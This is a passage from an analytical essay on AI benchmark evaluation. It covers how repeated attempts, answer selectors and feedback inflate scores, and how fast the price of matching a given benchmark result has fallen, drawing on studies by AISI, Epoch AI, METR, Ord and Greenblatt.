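Two of the benchmarks consist of mathematical word problems, which had no automatic checker. The researchers instead tried selecting answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer. On the harder set, MATH, coverage for one of Meta's Llama models rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best improvement by any selector was from 40.5% to 41.4%. At 10,000 attempts, the selectors missed an available right answer on more than half the problems.

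The score from voting levels off because a vote can solve only those problems where the right answer is the model's most common one, and a hundred or so attempts are enough to solve nearly all of them. Suppose the right answer comes up in 2% of attempts and one wrong answer in 5%. The wrong answer leads by about ten votes to four after 200 attempts and by about 500 to 200 after 10,000, so extra attempts only make it more certain to win.

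Some coverage is also luck. On MATH, the tiny model Pythia-160M raised its coverage from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Only the final answer counts, and it is often a short number or expression, so a weak model can probably hit many of them by chance in thousands of tries. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much stronger model on easier problems. On competitive programming, where an answer is a whole program, no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

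Even automated tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests, which could pass and fail the same code on different runs. In two cases, a sloppy fix left a list in no fixed order and passed only when the order happened to be right. Such a fix is more likely to pass at least once in 250 attempts than in a single attempt. Other tests were too strict, and on 35 of 122 programming problems they rejected at least one solution that the benchmark lists as correct.

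### AISI's test of budgets and feedback

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), the technical paper behind much of the AISI account described earlier, reports a much broader test on recent models. The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The paper also includes results that AISI had already collected on two hacking benchmarks, with ten models on one and five on the other, the newest from April 2026.

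| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | What decides whether an answer is right | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 86 | Automatic tests | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 100 | Automatic tests | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | A program written for each problem | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answers to health questions | 100 | A model applying physicians' criteria | 10 million |
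| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 100 | A model with the answer key | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag | Narrow hacking tasks | 71 | Finding a hidden string | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 | Steps completed, out of 32 | 100 million |

The token limits are generous. Evaluators usually stop at about 64,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 16,000 on HealthBench. When a run grew too long for the model to read in full, it replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

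A model could also submit up to 999 answers in one run. In the no-feedback condition, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the oracle-feedback condition, the evaluators told it whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each model had five runs at every task in each condition. A separate model ended a run if the answers began to repeat. The team removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model that can resubmit could work through the options.

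A run counted as solved if any of its submissions was right, so the scoring used the answer key to select a correct submission even in the no-feedback condition.

The next table shows the gains on the five main benchmarks in percentage points, averaged over the six models. The resubmission columns compare the first answer with the best one in the run. The last column compares one long run with ten short ones with the same total budget, where a task counts as solved if any of the ten succeeds.

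| Benchmark | Raising the usual token limit to the study's | Resubmitting, no feedback | Resubmitting, oracle feedback | Ten short runs instead of one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |

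The benefit of a checker is clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. Resubmission raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with oracle feedback. Around 16 of the 25 points gained with feedback came from the model being told "wrong" and trying something else, and nobody can give that feedback to a person with a real question. Feedback also had a statistically clear effect on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. On HealthBench, a model stops producing new ideas after a few answers, and on the other two it can often check its work by running code.

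The 9 points without feedback still overstate what a user would get, because a user who gets several answers has to choose one. In a second analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer of each no-feedback run, which is closer to ordinary use. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models settled on the right answer and kept it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

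In the table, a much larger token limit added almost nothing on HealthBench, but resubmitting and splitting the budget into ten runs both helped a lot. This is probably partly because the answers are short and nearly all the gain comes from the first three, which use few tokens.

Another part of the score may be noise in the grading. The model that graded HealthBench was typically off by about 0.24, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. These results use the best of several scores, which favors answers that were graded too high. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out because they are as often too high as too low, but that applies to averages. If the errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 too high. The errors tend to cluster on the same questions, which reduces the effect, but the HealthBench gains from extra tries are probably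 still overstated. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem. Its grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers that the team rechecked, so ten tries would produce a false success about 0.5% of the time.

METR's note gives another reason for caution. McFadyen and colleagues worked out the score at the usual limit from how far the long runs had got by that point. A model that expects to stop at 64,000 tokens may work differently from one that has millions, so the gains in the first column could be too high or too low.

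Splitting the budget into ten short runs helped a good deal on question-answering tasks, and much less on tasks that require building something up over many steps. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Across all five benchmarks, the gain from splitting the budget tended to be smaller for newer models. This counts against the idea that high-budget scores come mostly from making more attempts. These models increasingly use the extra computing to work longer on a single approach.

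The team also split the progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is how often it solves a task within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens that takes. The estimates below cover the change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Tokens per solved task |
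|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

The FrontierMath figures come from 12 problems and are very rough. Overall, newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and doing so more consistently, while token savings were less regular. So newer models do more than match an older model's high-budget results with fewer tokens, at least up to the budgets in this test.

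Reliability matters most for the third premise. If a better model succeeded on half of the $2 attempts in the earlier example instead of 2%, the expected cost of a success would fall from $100 to $4. With the checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, 99% of accepted answers would be right, up from 67%. A customer with no checker would get a right answer half the time. A result that depends on a very good selector today may need only a mediocre one after a model generation or two, if reliability on that task improves.

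### How much of o3's score came from extra attempts

In the o3 test on the ARC puzzles, the extra computing went into more attempts, and each tenfold increase added about 5 points. On the public puzzles, ARC Prize measured 82.8% at the lower setting and 91.5% at the higher. That is about 4 points per tenfold increase using the stated factor of 172, or about 4.5 using the factor of 86 from the token counts. AlphaCode also gained about 5 points per tenfold increase between a thousand and a million attempts.

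The differences between models were far larger. In an earlier test, ARC Prize had measured 18% on the semi-private puzzles for o1-preview, the first version of o3's predecessor. o3-preview scored 58 points higher at its lower setting, and the higher setting added another 12, so 83% of the total gain was already present at the lower setting. That share is 86% if measured from GPT-4o's 5%, and about 69% if measured from the roughly 50% scored by the strongest version of o1. At 5 points per tenfold increase in computing, going from 18% to 75.7% through extra attempts alone would take 11 such increases, or a hundred billion times the computing. A straight line can't be trusted that far, but it shows how little of the gain the 172-fold increase explains.

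Even the lower setting was not an ordinary use of the model. The model had practised on the public puzzles and made six attempts at each puzzle. Each attempt was roughly as long as a short novel, which leaves room for a lot of searching within it. Extending the line to one attempt gives about 72%, but the first few votes usually help more than later ones, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

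If the selector was a vote, as Mitchell understood, the higher setting would have gained its points on puzzles the model could already solve, but too rarely for six votes to show it. For example, if the right grid comes up in 10% of attempts, the most popular wrong grid in 8%, and the other answers are scattered, six attempts will miss the right grid entirely more than half the time. With 1,024 attempts, it beats the most popular wrong grid about 93% of the time. A vote can't pick out a single correct answer among a thousand wrong ones, because that answer would have only one vote. It also follows that voting had probably gained most of what it could by 1,024 attempts, and that a further tenfold increase would have added less than 5 points.

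### Is it only search?

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) argues that o3's score came from search. Pfister and Jud wrote it a few weeks after the test, and both worked at Lab42, an institute that had run earlier competitions on the same puzzles. In their account, every rule combines basic operations from a small set, such as mirroring a grid or changing a colour. Each puzzle comes with solved examples, so a solver can test a candidate rule on them before submitting anything. With enough computing, a solver can therefore try huge numbers of poor candidates and keep the one that fits. Pfister and Jud call this "massive trialling" and believe o3 was doing it.

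They argue that most problems don't allow this kind of trialling. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a wrong move while driving may cause an accident. A machine can sometimes rehearse in a simulation, but only where people understand the situation well enough to simulate it. They conclude that trialling cannot be a basis for general intelligence, which they define as achieving varied goals in varied and unfamiliar worlds, efficiently and with little prior knowledge.

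Massive trial and error is a weak description of how o3 worked. It relies on Chollet's unconfirmed guess about the model. A ten-by-ten grid with ten colours can also be filled in 10^100 ways, and o3 had only 1,024 attempts, so nearly all the narrowing down happened inside the model, before any selection among answers. Checking against the examples is also imperfect, since a rule can fit every example and still give the wrong grid for the test.

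Their point about other problems is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on how o3 worked. If a user gets only one try, the relevant number is p, the chance that a single attempt is right. The 98% chance of finding a right answer somewhere in 200 attempts doesn't help that user, so a high-budget score on such a task is little evidence of what they will get.

Many people do have a checker. A mathematician who uses Lean can select correct proofs with the same tool as Google DeepMind. A programmer with a good test suite can run a model overnight, discard forty failed attempts, and look only at the version that passes. For these users, search with a checker is a real capability, and calling it "only search" is a weak objection. Brown and colleagues found that it can even be cheaper than a single attempt by another model. Five attempts per problem by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench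 Lite for $10.80, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, though this again relies on the benchmark's own tests to select the successful attempt.

So the third premise holds for some kinds of work and fails for others, and the selector in the test is the thing to look at:

| Task | What picked the right answer in the test | Does a user have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Lean | Yes, once someone has written the statement in Lean |
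| Hacking | Whether the attack works | Yes, and so does a criminal |
| Changes to software | The benchmark's own tests | Only with tests that cover the fault |
| ARC puzzles | Probably a vote | Yes |
| Hard exam questions | The answer key | No |
| Health advice | Physicians' criteria | No |

McFadyen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider oracle feedback realistic where code, proofs or tools can confirm an answer, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

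In a lot of office work, a person has to check the output, which limits how much falling model prices can reduce the total cost. Suppose a model drafts a contract for $2, one draft in five is good enough to use, and a lawyer needs $200 worth of time to read each draft. A usable contract then costs $1,010 on average. If the model were free, it would still cost $1,000.

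## How fast the price of a fixed result falls

The argument's fourth premise is that the price will soon fall to a practical level. Excluding the cost of checking, the price of matching a benchmark score that some model has already reached has recently fallen by a factor of about 5 to 13 a year, and it has fallen fastest just after the first model reached that score.

### Five estimates

The research group Epoch AI published an early estimate in March 2025. For each milestone, such as GPT-4's score on a benchmark, the group listed the later models that scored at least as well for a lower price per token and fitted a trend line to the prices. Across six benchmarks, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, fell by a factor of 40 per year.

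These rates are rough. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model with a higher score, cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices alone give a drop of about 26 times a year, so the rate of 40 depends on how the line fits the models in between. The rate of 900 seems to be for matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, for which Epoch AI had four models released over seven months.

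Price per token also leaves out the number of tokens a model uses, which is large for reasoning models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price anyone charged for it. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. On GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 per year. When they included every model, the decline was almost a factor of two slower. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, they had only 21 price points, too few to rule out a lack of progress.

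Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) tracks the cost of scoring roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a harder mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. But each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

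The newest estimate shows a faster fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. A summary of the report by Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, puts the yearly factor at 16 to 19 for mathematics and 7 to 10 for game puzzles.

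They also found that the price of a given score falls more slowly over time, by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across score levels on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

In Roodman and Bye's most dramatic example, the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna about a year and a half later. They call the earlier model o3, but they give the release date of the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI didn't sell o3 until April 2025.

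Zhu (2026), of the Oxford Internet Institute, got a much lower rate in *The Price of Intelligence* by estimating how the typical price per token changed at constant capability. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and linked it to 21,024 list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the typical price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Other ways of handling measurement error and suspect benchmarks gave 29% to 59%. The price fell in steps when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale, and it did not fall between January and July 2026.

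| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to October 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | A score of 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | About 5 times |
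| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Zhu | A token from a typical model of a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

Roodman's estimate is more relevant to the fourth premise than Zhu's, because someone who wants a particular result can buy the cheapest model that delivers it. Zhu's index gives expensive listings that nobody has to choose the same weight as cheaper ones, and because it measures price per token, it leaves out any saving from shorter answers.

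These differences don't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest capable models, and their price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. But Zhu defined "capable" by levels that a half or a quarter of the models on sale had already passed in January 2025, so the fast early phase was probably over for many of those levels. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and found no clear decline. That series used token counts measured once, in mid-2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so, as Zhu says, it cannot test the 13-fold figure.

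### Where the savings come from

Part of the fall in price comes from distillation, in which a developer has a large model write out many solutions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model is cheaper to run because the cost of a token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, the learned numbers used to compute it. The chip must fetch each one from memory and do arithmetic with it. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues lists other ways to cut active parameters, including mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Successful attempts from an expensive run are good training data for distillation, so a high-budget result can help a developer train a cheaper model.

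Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same answer. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, shorter reasoning accounts for the entire saving, since the price per token went up. But in AISI's tests, this reduction was less regular than the growth in what models can solve at all.

Companies that run models also generate more tokens on the same chips by improving their serving software. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Other methods compress the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed, or group many users' requests so that the chip is rarely idle.

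Cheaper hardware contributes less to the fall in price than people might expect. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) similarly finds that the price of a unit of computing falls about 30% a year, or 41% when chips do arithmetic with fewer digits. At 1.49 times a year, a thousandfold fall in price from hardware alone would take about 17 years.

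Finally, prices can fall without any technical progress, because competition reduces sellers' profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can run these models because their parameters are public, so the cheapest host probably charges little more than its costs. They also divided out hardware gains of about 1.3 times a year and attributed the remaining fall, around 3 times a year, to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their figure for GPQA Diamond, 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75), but cautions that it comes from few open models over a short period.

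Multiplying the hardware and algorithm gains gives about 4 times a year. The rest of the 5 to 10 times that Gundlach and colleagues measured for all models may come from competition, or from techniques only the closed developers have. The source matters for forecasting because savings from competition stop once the price gets close to cost. In their earlier analysis, they estimated that open-weight prices fell 3 to 12 times a year, depending on the method, and thought that the falls of 100 to 1,000 times in the wider market were largely due to competition and other non-technical causes.

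### The ARC puzzles after o3

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles let us price a fixed result using a real high-budget example. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, collects ARC Prize's figures up to February 2026. The table uses ARC Prize's current price basis for o3-preview.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
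| o3-preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | By February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By February 2026 | 96.0% | $7.17 |

Within about 14 months, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the 87.5% score for about 1/2,400 of the price. Gemini 3 Flash, the only system in the table that costs less than a dollar, scored slightly below 87.5%.

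Whether these models are now cheaper than people depends on what a person's time costs. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, and Opus 4.6 costs well under that. Vahdati and colleagues value one or two minutes of work at median wages, or $0.30 to $0.60. They conclude that AI systems cost 10 to 100 times as much as people for comparable performance, but Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.17 in their own data, which contradicts this.

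They also argue that the 390-fold fall in cost from o3-preview to GPT-5.2 Pro mostly reflects fewer parallel attempts rather than more efficient reasoning. They infer this from o3-preview's two settings, not from a count of GPT-5.2 Pro's attempts. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Going from 1,024 attempts to 6 cut o3-preview's cost by a factor of about 170, and going from the 6-attempt setting to GPT-5.2 Pro cut it by only another factor of 2.3.

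But cutting the attempts also lowered o3-preview's score by 11.8 points. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 14.8 points higher than o3-preview did with six attempts, at less than half the price. A model that no longer needs a thousand attempts to reach a score is a better model, so fewer attempts and technical progress are partly the same improvement.

The six-attempt setting is a fairer starting point, because extra attempts account for much less of its cost. Gemini 3 Flash beat it by 9 points at about 1/160 of the price. Even if Flash made only one attempt per puzzle, that would explain at most a factor of 6, leaving a fall of more than 25 times in little over a year. Prices also fell on the harder second version of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 a puzzle in 2025, and 84.6% at $13.62 by February 2026.

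The fall in price supports the existence-proof reading. Chollet had expected the price to improve dramatically over months and years, and people could soon buy a better score for under $2. The search-and-selection reading was also correct that most of the $4,560 paid for extra attempts. At that point more spending barely raised o3-preview's score, so a modestly better model could match it for a small fraction of the money.

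The 2,400-fold fall is therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of other expensive results will drop. When nearly all the money goes on repeated attempts, a more reliable model can make most of that spending unnecessary. When it goes on one long piece of work that needs millions of tokens, the price can fall only as fast as tokens get cheaper and models learn to do the work in fewer steps.

### How long the wait is

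If a result costs C₀ today and its price falls by a factor of r each year, it costs C₀/rᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a target price C\* and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(C₀/C\*) / ln(r)

To fall from $10,000 to $10, a price has to drop a thousandfold. The wait depends heavily on r:

| Fall per year (r) | Basis | Years from $10,000 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.49 times | Cheaper chips alone | 17 |
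| 4 times | Chips and algorithms, open-weight models | 5.0 |
| 5 times | Low end of Gundlach and colleagues | 4.3 |
| 10 times | High end of Gundlach and colleagues | 3.0 |
| 13 times | Roodman | 2.7 |
| 40 times | Epoch AI on GPT-4's GPQA score | 1.9 |

The starting price matters less than people tend to think. Estimates of o3-preview's cost have differed tenfold, but an error of that size in C₀ changes the estimated time by only one year when r is 10 and 1.4 years when r is 5.

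The formula assumes a constant r, but Roodman and Bye found that r shrinks with age. To see how much this matters, suppose the rate falls from 75 times a year to 4.7 over the first two years, with its logarithm declining linearly, and then stays at 4.7.

| Required fall in price | Years at a constant 13 times | Years at the slowing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 | 2.7 |
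| 100,000 times | 4.5 | 5.6 |

The constant rate overestimates how long small price falls take and underestimates how long very large ones take. If "soon" means within a year or so, the fourth premise holds for results that are 10 times too expensive and, on Epoch AI's latest figures, for some that are 100 times too expensive. A result that is 1,000 times too expensive will more likely take two to five years to become affordable.

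The price of the ARC result fell faster than forecast. If it had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have taken 2.7 years to drop from $4,560 to the $5 that ARC Prize paid people, but it took about 14 months.

The formula is much less reliable for open mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra's five Erdős solutions cost over $44,000 each, including failed attempts. That price would take 1.5 years to reach $1,000 if it fell 13-fold a year and 2.4 years if it fell 5-fold, but nobody has measured r for such problems. Most of the $44,000 was spent on conjectures the model never solved, so the price will depend mainly on how many of them later models can solve.

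### How the estimates could mislead

Every estimate in the first table depends on benchmarks, and developers can tune their models to these or train on leaked questions. A small, cheap model trained this way looks more capable than it is, so the price of capability seems to fall faster than it does. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six showed a pattern that fits contamination. Dropping those six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged but cut the estimated price decline from 53% a year to 30% under one method.

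On a log scale, that is roughly half. If contamination inflated Roodman's figure in the same proportion, which nobody has shown, the true rate would be about 3.6 times a year and the thousandfold fall would take over five years. I don't think contamination can explain the whole trend, because the price falls a lot on every kind of test, including by at least 7 times a year on game puzzles. But it is a good reason to prefer the lower half of the range.

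Epoch AI acknowledged in a February 2026 analysis that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning they fail more easily on unfamiliar tasks, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A customer who needs the broader ability that a score is supposed to indicate may have to buy a larger model than the cheapest one that reaches that score. The price they pay still falls, but it lags behind the published trend by an amount nobody has measured.

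Distillation may also eventually stop lowering the price. Epoch AI expects that below some number of parameters, a model is too small to have strong general abilities, however it is trained. This limit affects old results first, because cheap models already achieve them, and it could be one reason prices fall more slowly as results age. A new high-budget result usually starts far above any such limit. Once a result reaches it, only better serving software, cheaper chips and lower profit margins can reduce the price further.

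Estimates from short periods can make prices seem to fall faster or slower than they do over the long run. Epoch AI warned in March 2025 that its fastest rates came from the most recent year and might not last. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Roodman's report shows FrontierMath costs barely changing between 2025 and 2026 and then dropping sharply in mid-2026, so an estimate made just before the drop would have been too slow. Prices fall in jumps when new models come out, so the formula is better at estimating a wait of several years than at predicting the price a few months ahead.

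These figures are also all prices, which can be below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Subsidies could explain some of it, but a constant subsidy lowers the price without making it fall any faster. If subsidies alone made prices fall 13-fold a year for two years, or 169-fold in total, companies that began by charging their full costs would end up charging less than 1% of them. Prices for open-weight models also fell several-fold a year, and the companies that host those models have less reason to sell at a loss. If the subsidies end, prices could jump once, and the waiting time would grow by however long the trend takes to undo the jump. If prices fall 5-fold a year, a doubling would add about five months.

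## Whether the best results are becoming unaffordable

The fixed-result price, which is the price of matching an old result, falls quickly, but the frontier cost, which is the cost of getting the best result available at a given date, can still rise. When people disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper, often one side is talking about the fixed-result price and the other about the frontier cost, so both can be right. In the invented example below, each year's best result costs three times as much at launch as the previous year's, and the price of every result then falls to a fifth of its level each year.

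| Result | Cost in year 0 | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of year 0 | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Best of year 1 | Out of reach | $300 | $60 |
| Best of year 2 | Out of reach | Out of reach | $900 |

Each result gets cheaper over time, but the cost of a new frontier result rises from $100 to $900. A customer who will pay at most $100 gets the first result immediately but waits about 8 months after launch for the second and about 16 months for the third, so ordinary use falls further behind the frontier each year.

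The finding that the delay is growing depends on the customer's limit staying at $100. If the newer results are longer tasks, they are worth more, and someone who pays $100 for one hour of work might well pay $900 for nine. So the cost ratio, the model's cost relative to a person's, is a better measure of affordability than the size of the bill.

### Ord's hourly cost

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. GPT-2 could do software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and by September 2025 the best models had a horizon of about two hours. Forecasters often extend this trend to predict when AI will do tasks that take a person a week or a year.

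In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord objected that the trend leaves out cost. If developers get longer horizons partly by spending ever more on each task, the best scores will increasingly depend on spending that customers can't afford. He compared this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

He also had a theoretical reason to expect rising costs. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, but inference costs money each time the model is used. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mainly by letting a model make good use of longer outputs. Its gains therefore make each task more expensive.

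To test this, Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of doing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in hours of human work. An agent that needs $20 for a task at its two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

METR couldn't simply give him the costs of its tests, because it deliberately spends past the point where a model stops improving, sometimes many times past it. He used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the money allowed per task, and he marked two points on each curve:

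- The sweet spot is the budget at which the hourly cost is lowest. Below it, 10% more money lengthens the horizon by more than 10%. Above it, the gain is less than 10%.
- The saturation point is where 10% more money lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledged that the exact threshold is arbitrary.

The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. The agents' costs depended heavily on how far Ord went along each curve:

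| Model | Cheaper point on its curve | Near its longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 an hour, at its sweet spot | $350 an hour, for 1.5-hour tasks |
| GPT-5 | About $13 an hour, for 45-minute tasks | $120 an hour, for 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour, at its sweet spot | $13 an hour, where its final plateau starts |

On these figures, o3 cost almost three times as much as an engineer at its longest horizon and still failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and he expected real-world use to lag further and further behind METR's trend.

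His own caveats weaken this finding considerably. He was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than the others, and he noted that METR seemed to have estimated their prices from o1, an expensive older model. Correcting the prices could make those models several times cheaper, and the gap was smaller in a second chart that used token counts instead of dollars. Some models also didn't submit answers until the budget had nearly run out, which distorted their curves. A couple of months later, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he called his finding "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

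### Longer tasks or more spending per hour of work

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that the cost of using AI for a task can rise for two reasons. The model may be doing a longer task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute for the same amount of human work. Only the second raises the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

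Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $4, and an engineer would charge $120. Next year's model does an eight-hour task for $32, and the engineer would charge $960. The model's cost has grown eightfold but is still 3.3% of the engineer's, so progress of this kind could continue indefinitely with the model remaining cheaper. If the model had cost $500 for the eight-hour task, the cost ratio would have jumped to 52%, and another jump of that size would make the model much more expensive than the engineer. Greenblatt therefore treats gains from a rising cost ratio as a one-time boost.

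Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 came mostly from longer tasks at a steady ratio, but he illustrated the argument with made-up curves. Ord replied that Greenblatt was "on to something", but doubted the distinction was quite right yet. He pointed out that newer models are not cheaper at every task length. In METR's token chart, o1 did better than o3 or GPT-5 at small budgets.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves do not show the best a model can do at each budget. Like McFadyen and colleagues, METR derived its small-budget results from large-budget runs. A model that left an essential part of the job until late therefore looks worse at small budgets than it would have if it had known the limit. Ord accepted this point, which also applies to his sweet spots.

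### What METR's test runs cost

A commenter on *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, the version of Greenblatt's post on the blog of his employer, Redwood Research, had analyzed METR's public data in more detail. The commenter estimated each run's cost from its token count and the model's price, then divided it by METR's figure for what a person would cost. For each model, the commenter found the median cost ratio among successful runs on tasks close to its 50% time horizon.

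For current frontier models, the cost ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among solved tasks, longer ones did not have higher cost ratios than shorter ones. Models probably solve mainly the cheaper long tasks, but only solved tasks lengthen the time horizon, so expensive successes can't be driving the trend.

The analyst also asked how fast progress would look to a customer with a spending limit. The affordable time horizon is the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within a given share of the human cost. If a model completes 60% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes stay under the limit, it completes 54% of the tasks within the limit, so its affordable horizon is at least two hours. From 2024 onwards, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with limits of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second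 of the human cost, and with no limit.

If spending is limited to one thirty-second of the wages of an engineer paid $120 an hour, the limit is $3.75 for one hour of work and $30 for eight hours. So the largest bills can keep rising, as Ord suspected, while the work stays cheap compared with wages.

### Why the two methods disagree

Ord's method divides a budget by a time horizon, but the tasks that require the large budget are mostly longer than the horizon. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of every length, so solving a few very long tasks raises the whole curve.

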